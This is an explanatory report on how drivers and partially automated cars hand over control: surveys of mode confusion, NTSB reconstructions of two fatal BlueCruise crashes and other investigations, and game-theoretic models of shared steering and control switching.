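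They also expected a more capable car to keep doing more after they intervened. After braking in conditional automation, 48 per cent thought the car would keep steering, compared with 23 per cent in partial automation. Over 99 per cent said they would keep their hands on the wheel after any intervention in partial automation. In conditional automation, 34 per cent said they would not after braking, and 40 per cent after pressing the accelerator.

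Kim and colleagues compared respondents' answers about partial automation with the owner's manuals of nine makes, including Audi and Volvo. All nine switch off speed and distance control when the driver brakes, as most respondents expected. Five also switch off steering assistance, so a driver who expects the car to keep steering could brake for the cones and then drift towards them. When the driver turns the wheel, all nine keep controlling speed and distance, although nearly half the respondents thought the driver would have to control both. Five makes switch off steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel. Pressing the accelerator switches off speed control in roughly half the makes, though some of these require a long press. A driver who has learned how one make behaves can therefore be wrong about another.

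People agreed far more about what a takeover request meant. Fewer than 10 per cent thought the car would still be in charge of any task afterwards. When asked how they would take over, 73 per cent said they would put their hands on the wheel, 55 per cent would press the brake and 34 per cent would press a button (they could choose several answers). The two Gothenburg drivers who gripped the wheel and left the buttons alone did what most people say they would do. The simplest lesson for designers is to let a natural response end the automation, or to tell the driver at once that the automation is still on.

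The survey measures what people expect in imagined situations, and most respondents had never used lane keeping. The word "mainly" is also ambiguous, because a driver with light steering assistance could fairly claim to be doing most of the steering. The manuals date from 2021 to 2023, and carmakers may have changed the rules since.

### Does the steering assistance stay on?

Experience does not seem to solve the problem. For *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 US owners who regularly used partial automation made by Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford or Nissan. They did the survey for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

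The survey concerned cooperative steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. For example, a driver passing a wide lorry might move over slightly to leave more room. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping during such a move, while those from Tesla and GM stopped. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Tesla drivers then had to switch the assistance back on. GM's system could resume automatically, sometimes after a delay, but only once the driver had re-centred the car and stopped steering.

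The owners watched a video of this manoeuvre and said how their own car would respond. In all four groups, most thought the assistance would stay on, and a small minority thought it would switch off fully. Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong. If they act on that belief, they may steer around the lorry and then let go of the wheel, leaving nobody steering.

Owners were also confused about hands-free driving. The Tesla and Nissan systems required hands on the wheel, yet 45 per cent of Tesla owners and 38 per cent of Nissan owners thought they could let go for 30 seconds or longer. The GM and Ford systems allowed extended hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59 per cent of GM owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners thought their system was not designed for it.

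These figures may understate the confusion among owners. To exclude people who didn't have the systems, Mueller and colleagues asked everyone to find three pieces of information on a picture of the car's display, and 1,491 people failed. Some of them may have been owners who couldn't read their own displays.

The survey also suggests that a design can affect drivers who don't understand it. Owners watched a video of their make of car coming up behind a pickup with a trailer that was weaving in and out of its lane. About 5 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners said they would keep both hands off the wheel, compared with about 10 per cent of Tesla and GM owners. After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, the researchers put the relative difference at 48 per cent, which amounts to a few people in every hundred. Perhaps cars that tolerate small corrections encourage drivers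 to make them. But people who like to steer may choose different cars, and the survey only recorded what owners said they would do.

### What a name does before the first drive

Drivers start forming beliefs about a car before they sit in it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey that asked 2,005 US drivers what seemed safe to do with five Level 2 systems, identified by name. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*, 48 per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 per cent for the others. Respondents may also have known Tesla's reputation, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the name.

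*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. Singer and Jenness gave 90 people who had never used Level 2 automation the same car, a 2018 Cadillac with GM's Super Cruise, and covered its logos. Half were told the system was called DriveAssist and received materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others were told it was called AutonoDrive and received materials that stressed its abilities and how much work it saved. Both versions contained the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

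The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials differed in emphasis. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and the narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. Other participants got a printed guide or a demonstration on the road instead of a video, and these differed in the same way. Everyone then answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a motorway.

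Nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to pay attention throughout. But the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the system, even in situations it could not handle, and were more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. These differences often persisted after the drive. In some cases, people became more confident that the car could deal with a hazard beyond its abilities, presumably because nothing had gone wrong during the drive.

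The name mainly affected what people believed and said they would do. The driving differences that Singer and Jenness emphasise came from the type of training. People who saw a live demonstration kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longest, and they were the least likely to respond promptly when the car handed back control without warning. They also rated their training as the most useful.

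Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment in which Körber and colleagues gave drivers introductory material designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 car. Drivers given the trust-raising material looked away from the road more, responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a critical situation, and were more likely to crash.

In the payoff example, p is the driver's belief that the car can get through alone. The maker's brochure helps to set p before the car has moved, and a safe first drive can raise it further. Any software that later tries to influence the driver has to start from that belief. This doesn't show that a car's software takes advantage of the belief, but over-optimistic marketing means that a warning has to correct a larger error. Singer and Jenness note that US investigators have already cited overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in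 a fatal crash.

### Display, rules, expectations or marketing?

None of these studies tests the four explanations against one another, and each explanation accounts for some errors better than others. Displays seem to work best for telling drivers about a duty that doesn't change. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a permanent icon or text helped people understand that Level 2 required hands on the wheel. Displays help less with a change that the driver isn't expecting. In the 21-driver study, people missed such a change despite the sound.

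The number of modes also matters. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues also describe, people made more mode errors when they alternated between partial and conditional automation than when they had only partial automation. Rules that differ between makes should mainly confuse people who change cars, so these differences can't easily explain why Tesla owners were wrong about their own cars after owning them for 21 months on average.

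Prior expectations fit that result better. Owners of four different systems mostly gave the same answer about steering, as if they had already believed it before using the system. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people may generalise from features such as automatic emergency braking, which stay on whatever the driver does. Driving doesn't necessarily correct such expectations. Singer and Jenness cite a two-month study of 15 drivers in which participants tended to forget limits of adaptive cruise control that they had learned in training but never encountered on the road.

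The AAA experiment is the best evidence on marketing because it assigned the descriptions at random, but with 90 people split among six versions, it can't measure small effects. The IIHS survey also gives reason for caution, because about half the owners of the GM and Ford systems didn't believe they could work hands-free, even though, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the makers advertise that ability heavily.

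A driver who mistakes the mode can also fail to act on a signal that works as its designer intended. Suppose a Level 2 car brakes lightly before the cones to make its driver doubt that it can handle them. A driver who thinks Level 3 is on may feel the braking and doubt the car, but still wait for the takeover request.

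## What have crash investigations found about failed handoffs?

Drivers in the surveys and filmed drives made mistakes, but those studies could not show what happens when a mistake coincides with a hazard. Crash investigators can sometimes recover a record of what both the driver and the car did in the last seconds before a crash. Two of the most detailed records come from fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

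### The last 30 seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in hands-free mode, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, though his blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

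Mode confusion is an unlikely explanation for the Ford crash. The car had changed several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise during the half-hour trip. The most complete record of these changes covers ten minutes and ends five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time, BlueCruise twice went from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and both times the driver held it within two seconds. He also correctly told police that BlueCruise was on when he crashed.

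The distances below assume that the car held a steady 120 km/h.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | Light and chime tell the driver to look at the road |
| 12 s | 400 m | Honda comes into clear line of sight |
| 8 s | 270 m | Same alert again |
| Last 5 s | 170 m to 0 | Driver looks mostly at the centre screen; no alert |

The car gave this alert only after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. He must therefore have looked away by about 13 seconds before impact and missed the moment when the Honda came into view. The alert came eight seconds before impact, which still left him time to stop. A driver who took 3.5 seconds to act, the median in Melcher's experiment, would have had 150 metres left and could have stopped by braking at 3.7 metres per second squared. But the alert was only a prompt to look at the road, which one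 look was enough to end, and not a request to take over.

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen, which was showing directions to a charging station, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. In between, he glanced ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. (One passage in the NTSB report gives about one second, but the report's conclusions about the driver use the lower figure.) Such short glances do little good on a quiet road at night. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1 per cent of driving scenes contained a hazard. People who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time.

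### What the driver and the software each got wrong

The driver relied on the car to handle a situation it was not built for. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react to a stationary vehicle under most of the conditions present that night. In terms of the payoff example, the car's true chance of coping with the Honda was close to zero.

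The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. The NTSB concluded that the driver understood the system's functions and limitations, but this can be true only in the general sense that he knew he had to supervise it. He had probably never encountered this limit in the nearly 12,000 miles the car had covered since he bought it new.

The monitoring software wrongly rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact, with medium to high confidence. It counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds without ever getting an alert. The camera's only image, from two seconds before impact, shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, although it might have caught a blink.

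Either error alone might have been survivable. An attentive driver could have steered around the Honda, as the driver of a car ahead had just done, and more accurate monitoring might have made the Ford's driver look up for longer. Two weeks later he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". If he meant it, he had overestimated his own attention, as the software had.

BlueCruise's alerts followed fixed timers, and nothing in the NTSB's evidence suggests that the system gave or withheld them to influence what the driver believed, so this was not strategic automation. A fixed rule can still shape habits. If a brief look always silences the chime, drivers may learn that a brief look is enough, though the investigation could not show whether this driver had learned that.

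### Alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Hyundai stopped in the left lane of a Philadelphia motorway. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both died. The NTSB estimates the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit, and a blood test also found cannabis. Her car was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

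The Ford's speed left its driver much less time and room to stop. According to the NTSB, the shape of the road allowed a clear view of the Hyundai from at least 160 metres, which is about five seconds at the Ford's speed and nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. A driver who took 3.5 seconds to act would have had about 90 metres left at the limit, enough to stop without braking hard. At the Ford's speed, the same driver would have had less than 50 metres, too little to stop even with full braking. The Ford's driver may have had even less room, because a car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have been hiding them.

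The Ford's sensors registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero, when emergency braking requires five. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

As in San Antonio, the monitoring software rated the driver attentive, this time with high confidence. It had alerted her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash, and for the last five seconds her eyes pointed at the windscreen. But the camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight to the road. The NTSB thinks she probably held it there to avoid alerts. If so, she had adapted to what the software could detect, while the software kept applying the same rule.

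The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash, because a driver that drunk might well have crashed while driving manually. Investigators cannot separate the effect of BlueCruise from that of the alcohol.

### The probable causes and Ford's explanation

The NTSB said the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was again the driver's failure to respond, both because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and because of distraction, which the NTSB again linked to overreliance. The NTSB listed speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

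Ford's optional speed-limit function let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit, and BlueCruise also worked with the function off. The car's map still listed the old 55 mph limit for the roadworks, where the temporary limit was 45 mph. Unless the camera read the temporary signs, the function would have allowed 75 mph there. The car does not record whether the driver had the function switched on.

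Ford told the NTSB that it had limited braking for stationary objects because of false alarms. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden, needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Ford considers its approach consistent with the industry's. The NTSB agreed that the car's collision avoidance systems probably could not have prevented either crash, but it did not accept how Ford had built hands-free driving around those systems. It called for changes to the monitoring and the speed settings.

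The concern about false alarms is a fair reason for not braking. But it does not explain why the manual left out that the car would not slow for a stopped vehicle when travelling above 65 mph, or why the car offered hands-free driving at up to 80 mph.

### An override in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a partial automation system, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

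The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation. The NTSB's preliminary report leaves the cause of the crash open, although the article states that the NTSB blamed the driver and not the software. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to Covering Katy, a local news site.

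The pedal data are good evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but much weaker evidence that the driver understood the situation and had resumed driving. An unconscious person's foot can press a pedal, and a confused driver can mistake the accelerator for the brake. Someone who only wants to go faster may expect the car to keep steering, as many respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues did. Nobody has established which of these, if any, happened in Katy.

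Some systems do keep steering. When a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free BlueCruise, the car switches to hands-required mode and stays in its lane. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB found no override before the impact but one 0.2 seconds after it, presumably because the collision threw the driver against the controls. That override was plainly not a takeover, and software that treats every override as one will sometimes give up control when the driver hasn't taken it.

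### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla and comma.ai

NHTSA, the US regulator, looks for defects across whole fleets. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis, and neither is a finding that a defect exists.

| System and concern | Opened | Latest stage | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD, poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis, March 2026 | 9 crashes, 1 death |
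| Tesla FSD, traffic violations | October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation | 14 crashes, 23 injuries |
| comma.ai's openpilot, vehicles ahead | September 2026 | Preliminary evaluation | 5 crashes, 3 deaths |

The visibility investigation concerns handoffs most directly. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether FSD can detect that its view of the road has got worse and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". A driver who can see fog may not know that the cameras are failing. CBT News, a motor trade outlet, reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and that NHTSA thinks Tesla's software update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

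The investigation into traffic violations covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA lists cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged. Drivers may have little time to step in when a car that has been behaving normally suddenly does either.

Comma.ai sells a windscreen-mounted device that runs openpilot, its open-source driver assistance software, on cars from other makers. NHTSA is investigating five openpilot crashes that killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana, a Toyota hit an empty police car that had its warning lights on. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outsiders, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). A device can also be powered on without openpilot controlling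 the car, as another Chinese report notes (汽车商业评论, *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, 2026). NHTSA therefore has to establish which software was running and whether it was controlling the car.

NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after Tesla recalled every car equipped with it. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It analysed 109 crashes in detail and judged that the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more in 54 per cent of them. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Late braking is expected in a sample of crashes, since drivers who braked in time mostly aren't in it. The visibility figures are more informative,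 because they suggest that many of these drivers had time to act.

### Counting crashes when the automation switches off

A count of crashes in which automation was on at the moment of impact would miss any in which it switched off one second earlier. NHTSA's reporting order avoids this. The NTSB explains that manufacturers must report a crash if Level 2 automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if somebody died or an airbag deployed.

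Neither Ford crash seems to have involved a last-second disengagement. In Philadelphia, hands-free mode was on until impact and off afterwards. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise recorder failed, but the monitoring recorder, which works only while BlueCruise is engaged, captured the last five seconds.

The 30-second rule is deliberately broad. It includes crashes where the driver had overridden the automation moments earlier, so a crash's inclusion does not show that the software was in control, let alone at fault. The rule can also miss some cases of mode confusion, such as when a driver switches off the automation by accident and discovers this only when the car fails to slow a minute later.

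A larger problem is that manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 per cent of the national total. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Tesla's reporting also has gaps. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of its late reports, and Tesla has told the regulator that limits in its data may have led it to under-report the visibility crashes.

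Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate, which also requires the distance people drive with the automation on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report that distance, and by 2020 it had classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Crash files also omit cases where a driver noticed a problem and took over in time. They can show how supervision failed in a particular car, but not how often it fails or whether the same people would have crashed more without automation.

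The NTSB cites an IIHS study that compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash avoidance features. The study found no lower crash rate with partial automation. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer hands-free systems.

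## How is a handoff modelled as a game?

The alerts in both Ford crashes followed fixed timers. Software that chose when and how to hand over control would need a model of how the driver responds to the car, and of how the car's best action depends on that response. Game theory offers two main types of such models. In steering games, the driver and the automation turn the same wheel while authority passes gradually to the driver. In switching games, only one of them drives at a time, and the model calculates when control should switch. Researchers have tested most of these models only in computer simulations.

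### Two torques on one steering wheel

If the car at the roadworks hands over its steering gradually, the driver and an electric motor both turn the steering column for a few seconds. The best torque (turning force) for each depends on the other's. For example, the driver can apply less if the motor is already turning the car away from the cones. A differential game models situations like this, in which players act continuously on a physical system and each incurs a penalty that builds up over time.

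Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, use a standard version. Its state, x, is a list of six numbers that describe how far the car's motion is from what it should be, including its sideways position, its heading and the angle of the steering wheel. On a straight path, the state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + B_D u_D + B_A u_A

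Here u_D is the driver's torque and u_A is the automation's. The matrix A describes how the car moves if nobody applies any torque, and B_D and B_A describe how each torque changes that motion. The car's speed is constant. Each player i (D for the driver, A for the automation) minimises a cost:

J_i = ½ x(T)ᵀ S_i x(T) + ½ ∫ [xᵀ Q_i x + u_iᵀ R_i u_i] dt

The integral runs from now until time T, which is 1.5 seconds ahead in this study. The raised ᵀ means that a matrix or list is transposed. Q_i sets how heavily player i penalises being off the path, R_i sets the penalty for effort, and S_i sets the penalty for any error left at the end. All the terms are quadratic, so an error of 20 centimetres carries four times the penalty of one of 10.

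In equilibrium, each player's torque is

u_i = −R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i x

This is a feedback law, so the torque depends only on where the car is now. The matrix P_i converts the current error into future cost for player i. B_iᵀ selects the part of that cost the player's torque can affect, and R_i⁻¹ reduces the torque when effort is penalised heavily. The minus sign makes the torque push against the error.

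The remaining task is to find P_D and P_A. Each satisfies a Riccati equation, a type of equation that control engineers use to find the best feedback. With F_i short for B_i R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ, and j for the other player, it is

−dP_i/dt = P_i A + Aᵀ P_i + Q_i − P_i F_i P_i − P_i F_j P_j − P_j F_j P_i

A computer starts from P_i = S_i at time T and works backwards. Without the last two terms, this would be the equation for someone steering alone. Those terms contain P_j, so neither equation can be solved without the other. They are how the model represents the fact that each player allows for the other's steering. (The paper prints the equation with one of the two missing.)

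### A one-number version

The effect of the coupling is easier to see in a much simpler game. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre, and suppose that each player directly sets part of the speed at which the car moves sideways. Each pays q_i y² for error plus u_i² for effort, with no time limit. The equilibrium is then u_i = −k_i y, where the gains k_D and k_A satisfy

q_i = k_i² + 2 k_i k_j

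A gain of 1 means that a player facing a 10-centimetre error moves the car back at 10 centimetres a second. A player with q = 3 who steers alone has a gain of √3, or about 1.73. When two players with q = 3 steer together, each has a gain of only 1, because each allows for the other's help. Their combined gain is 2, so they correct the error a little faster than one player would alone.

A player who misjudges how much the other is helping will steer with the wrong force. If the driver in this game relies on the automation's gain of 1 but the automation has switched off, the car returns to the centre at half the expected rate, at least until the driver notices. This mistake can't happen in the equilibrium because, by assumption, each player knows what the other is doing.

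### How authority moves from the car to the driver

To turn this game into a takeover, Shehmar and colleagues let the weights on tracking error change over time:

Q_D(t) = α(t) Q_D^max and Q_A(t) = (1 − α(t)) Q_A^max

At α = 0 the automation has full authority, and at α = 1 the driver does. Raising α increases the driver's penalty for leaving the path and reduces the automation's, and the feedback laws then shift the steering effort accordingly. This differs from the weighted sum described earlier, in which λ mixed the two inputs directly. In the one-number game, with total weight of 6 divided between the players, the results are:

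| α | Driver's gain | Automation's gain | Driver's share of the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.45 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.77 | 0.38 | 82% |
| 1 | 2.45 | 0 | 100% |

A driver with three quarters of the weight does more than four fifths of the steering. The combined gain falls from 2.45 when one player has all the weight to 2 when the weight is split evenly, because each player leaves some of the steering to the other.

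The car's software can change Q_A at any time, but it can't set Q_D, which describes how much the driver cares about staying on the path. The equations raise Q_D on a schedule, so they are accurate only if the driver becomes more engaged on the same schedule. A simulated driver always does, but a real driver may still be distracted, for example by putting away a phone.

### Step, linear, sigmoid and adaptive transitions

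Shehmar and colleagues compare authority transition functions, or rules for α. A step gives the driver full authority at once. A linear rule transfers authority at a constant rate, and a sigmoid follows an S-shaped curve, slow at the start and end. An exponential rule transfers authority quickly at first and then more slowly, while an equal-share rule holds α at 0.5. The table shows α for a transition that runs from 3 to 8 seconds, as in their simulations. The values that set how sharply the sigmoid and exponential curves bend are illustrative.

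| Rule | At 4 s | At 5.5 s | At 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Equal share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive | 0.50 or less | 0.50 or less | 0.50 or less |

The adaptive rule is the paper's own proposal:

α = 1 − min(0.5 + c₁ε_y + c₂ε_ψ, 1)

Here ε_y is the sideways error, ε_ψ is the heading error, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The automation regains more authority as the car strays further from the path.

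To test the rules, the researchers simulated a car at 120 km/h that had to move 3.75 metres sideways to avoid an obstacle. In a second, harder manoeuvre, the car also had to return to its lane. They scored each run by adding up the squared errors in position and heading, the car's sideways slip and the driver's steering, with each term scaled to count equally.

The step did worst in both manoeuvres and the adaptive rule did best, so the linear and sigmoid rules fell in between. Shehmar and colleagues give percentages only for the equal-share and adaptive rules in the double lane change. Equal sharing had 10.64 per cent less error than the step. The adaptive rule reduced error by 14.44 per cent, though the wording leaves it unclear whether that is relative to the step or a further reduction beyond equal sharing. For one driver in the single lane change, steering input ranged from −2.0 to +1.9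 with the step and from −0.9 to +0.9 with the adaptive rule. In the double lane change, it ranged from −3.2 to +2.1 with the step and from −1.8 to +1.0 with the adaptive rule.

The adaptive rule may have performed better because the automation did more of the driving, not because the rule adapted. The formula gives a driver who follows the path perfectly α = 0.5, and any error reduces that. So until the transition ends and α jumps to 1, the automation has at least as much authority as it would under equal sharing. The driver's steering also counts as part of the error, which favours a rule that gives the driver less to do.

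The researchers tested these transitions only in simulations, using mathematical models of drivers. To set the weight Q_D^max in each model, they recorded ten people aged 23 to 32 steering along a set path in a simulator and fitted a separate value to each person. They left testing the transitions on people for future work.

### Thirty-two drivers with half the controls

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler form of shared takeover in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. They put 32 drivers in a simulator on a misty urban road, behind a car that sometimes braked at 9.8 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can. When the automation requested a takeover, it either switched off or kept half the control, with λ fixed at 0.5. The automation imitated a recorded drive by an experienced driver and did not respond to what the participant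 did, so this was not a game.

The request came one second before the car ahead braked in the ordinary version, and at the same moment in the urgent version. Shared control significantly increased the smallest time to collision in both versions, but had no significant effect on two other measures, which tracked how long drivers were in danger and how severe the danger was. In the urgent version, 26 drivers kept a margin at least 0.2 seconds larger with shared control, five did about the same, and one did worse.

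The one driver who did clearly worse under shared control had a workload score almost 19 points higher than when driving without it. Scores rose by about six points on average among the five drivers whose margins hardly changed, and hardly at all on average among the 26 who improved. Zhou and colleagues conclude that shared control overloads some drivers and makes them less safe, and they suggest training. The evidence on safety is weak because only one driver did clearly worse, but the increase in workload is plausible. Changes in workload varied widely among the 26, so some of them must have found sharing harder too.

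The driver who did worse had reacted faster with shared control but didn't slow the car effectively, possibly because the driver's share of control was fixed at half. With λ = 0.5, if the driver brakes fully and the automation doesn't brake, the car brakes at half strength. An adaptive rule might avoid this if it responds to the right signal. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 drivers using a design that adjusts the car's authority to muscle activity in the driver's forearm, which at least measures whether the driver is trying to steer.

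### From computer security to takeovers

In many cars, control passes all at once when the driver presses a button or the brake. Switching games, which come from computer security, suit these cars better. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a hacker and a defender who compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any time, but each move lowers that player's score, so both try to hold the resource for as long as possible without moving too often. A player can find out who holds it only by making a move.

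*FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) applied the idea to a moving physical system. Whoever has control determines where the system goes next, and the penalty for seizing control can vary with the system's state. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. If both try to take control at once, their moves cancel out. In equilibrium, both players act at random with calculated probabilities, because an opponent could exploit a predictable plan.

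Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, turned the opponents into partners. The driver and the automation now minimise the same total cost, so neither needs to be unpredictable. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, developed the model further. In both versions, time passes in steps, and at each step either player can act or stay idle:

| Who is driving | Driver alone acts | Automation alone acts | Both act |
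|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver keeps control | Driver keeps control | Automation takes control |
| Automation | Driver takes control with probability p | Automation keeps control | Driver takes control |

The human has the stronger position. The automation can never take control without the driver's agreement, while the driver can try to override the automation. Here p is the probability that an override succeeds. (In the earlier payoff example, p stood for the driver's belief about the car.)

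The two papers explain p differently. Flip Co-op treats it as uncertainty about the human's intent and suggests that it would be 1 if driver and automation had exactly the same goals. Flip-Team treats it as the reliability of the override. Delays in the interface or the car's own logic might reduce that reliability. Flip-Team's later explanation fits cars better, because a driver who grips the wheel of a car that responds only to a button has failed to take over, even if driver and automation have the same goals.

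In FlipIt, players don't know who is in control until they move, much like the drivers who thought the car was steering until it failed to slow down. The later games, which model cars instead of passwords, also drop this useful uncertainty. Both players always know who is driving, so mode confusion cannot occur.

### Retain, override or hand off

Suppose the automation is driving. Let V_A be the expected future cost if it is still driving at the next step, and V_H the cost if the human is. The human pays h for taking over, which covers the effort of switching attention and the risk of the transition. The automation pays a for its part in an agreed handoff. The three sensible choices then cost:

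- retain: V_A
- override: h + pV_H + (1 − p)V_A
- agreed handoff: h + a + V_H

An agreed handoff always works, whereas an override may fail but avoids the automation's cost, a. The comparison depends on the gap d = V_A − V_H, which is how much worse it would be to leave the automation driving. Subtracting V_H from each total leaves a cost of d if the automation keeps driving, h + (1 − p)d for an override and h + a for an agreed handoff.

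Let h = 2, a = 3 and p = 0.5.

| Gap d | Retain | Override | Agreed handoff | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | Retain |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | Override |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | Agreed handoff |

When the gap is small, taking over isn't worth the effort. At a gap of 5, a low-effort attempt that works half the time is worth making. At a gap of 7, a failed attempt would be bad enough to justify the extra effort of one that is certain to work.

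Comparing the choices in pairs gives the exact thresholds. Overriding beats retaining when d is above h/p, which is 4 here. An agreed handoff beats overriding when d is above a/(1 − p), which is 6. So the best policy is to retain when d is below 4, override between 4 and 6, and hand off above 6.

If the human is driving instead, control passes to the automation only when both agree, and that is worthwhile only if the automation's future cost is lower by more than h + a, or 5. Whoever is driving should therefore carry on when d is anywhere from −5 to 4. This stops control from switching back and forth whenever one of them becomes slightly better than the other.

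### When an override is never worth trying

An override can be the best choice only if h/p is no larger than a/(1 − p), since otherwise there is no gap that is above the first threshold and below the second. Rearranging gives a minimum reliability:

p ≥ h/(h + a)

In the example this is 0.4. If the override is less reliable than that, with p = 0.25, then h/p rises to 8 and a/(1 − p) falls to 4. Any gap large enough to justify an unreliable attempt now also justifies a certain handoff. That leaves only retaining control and handing it off, so control should pass when d exceeds h + a, which is 5.

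The theorem printed in Flip-Team is wrong for this case, and so is the similar one in Flip Co-op. The proofs compare override with retaining, and the agreed handoff with override, but never the agreed handoff with retaining, so h + a is missing from the thresholds for when the automation is driving. With p = 0.25, the theorem's thresholds are 4 and 8, but the right answer is 5.

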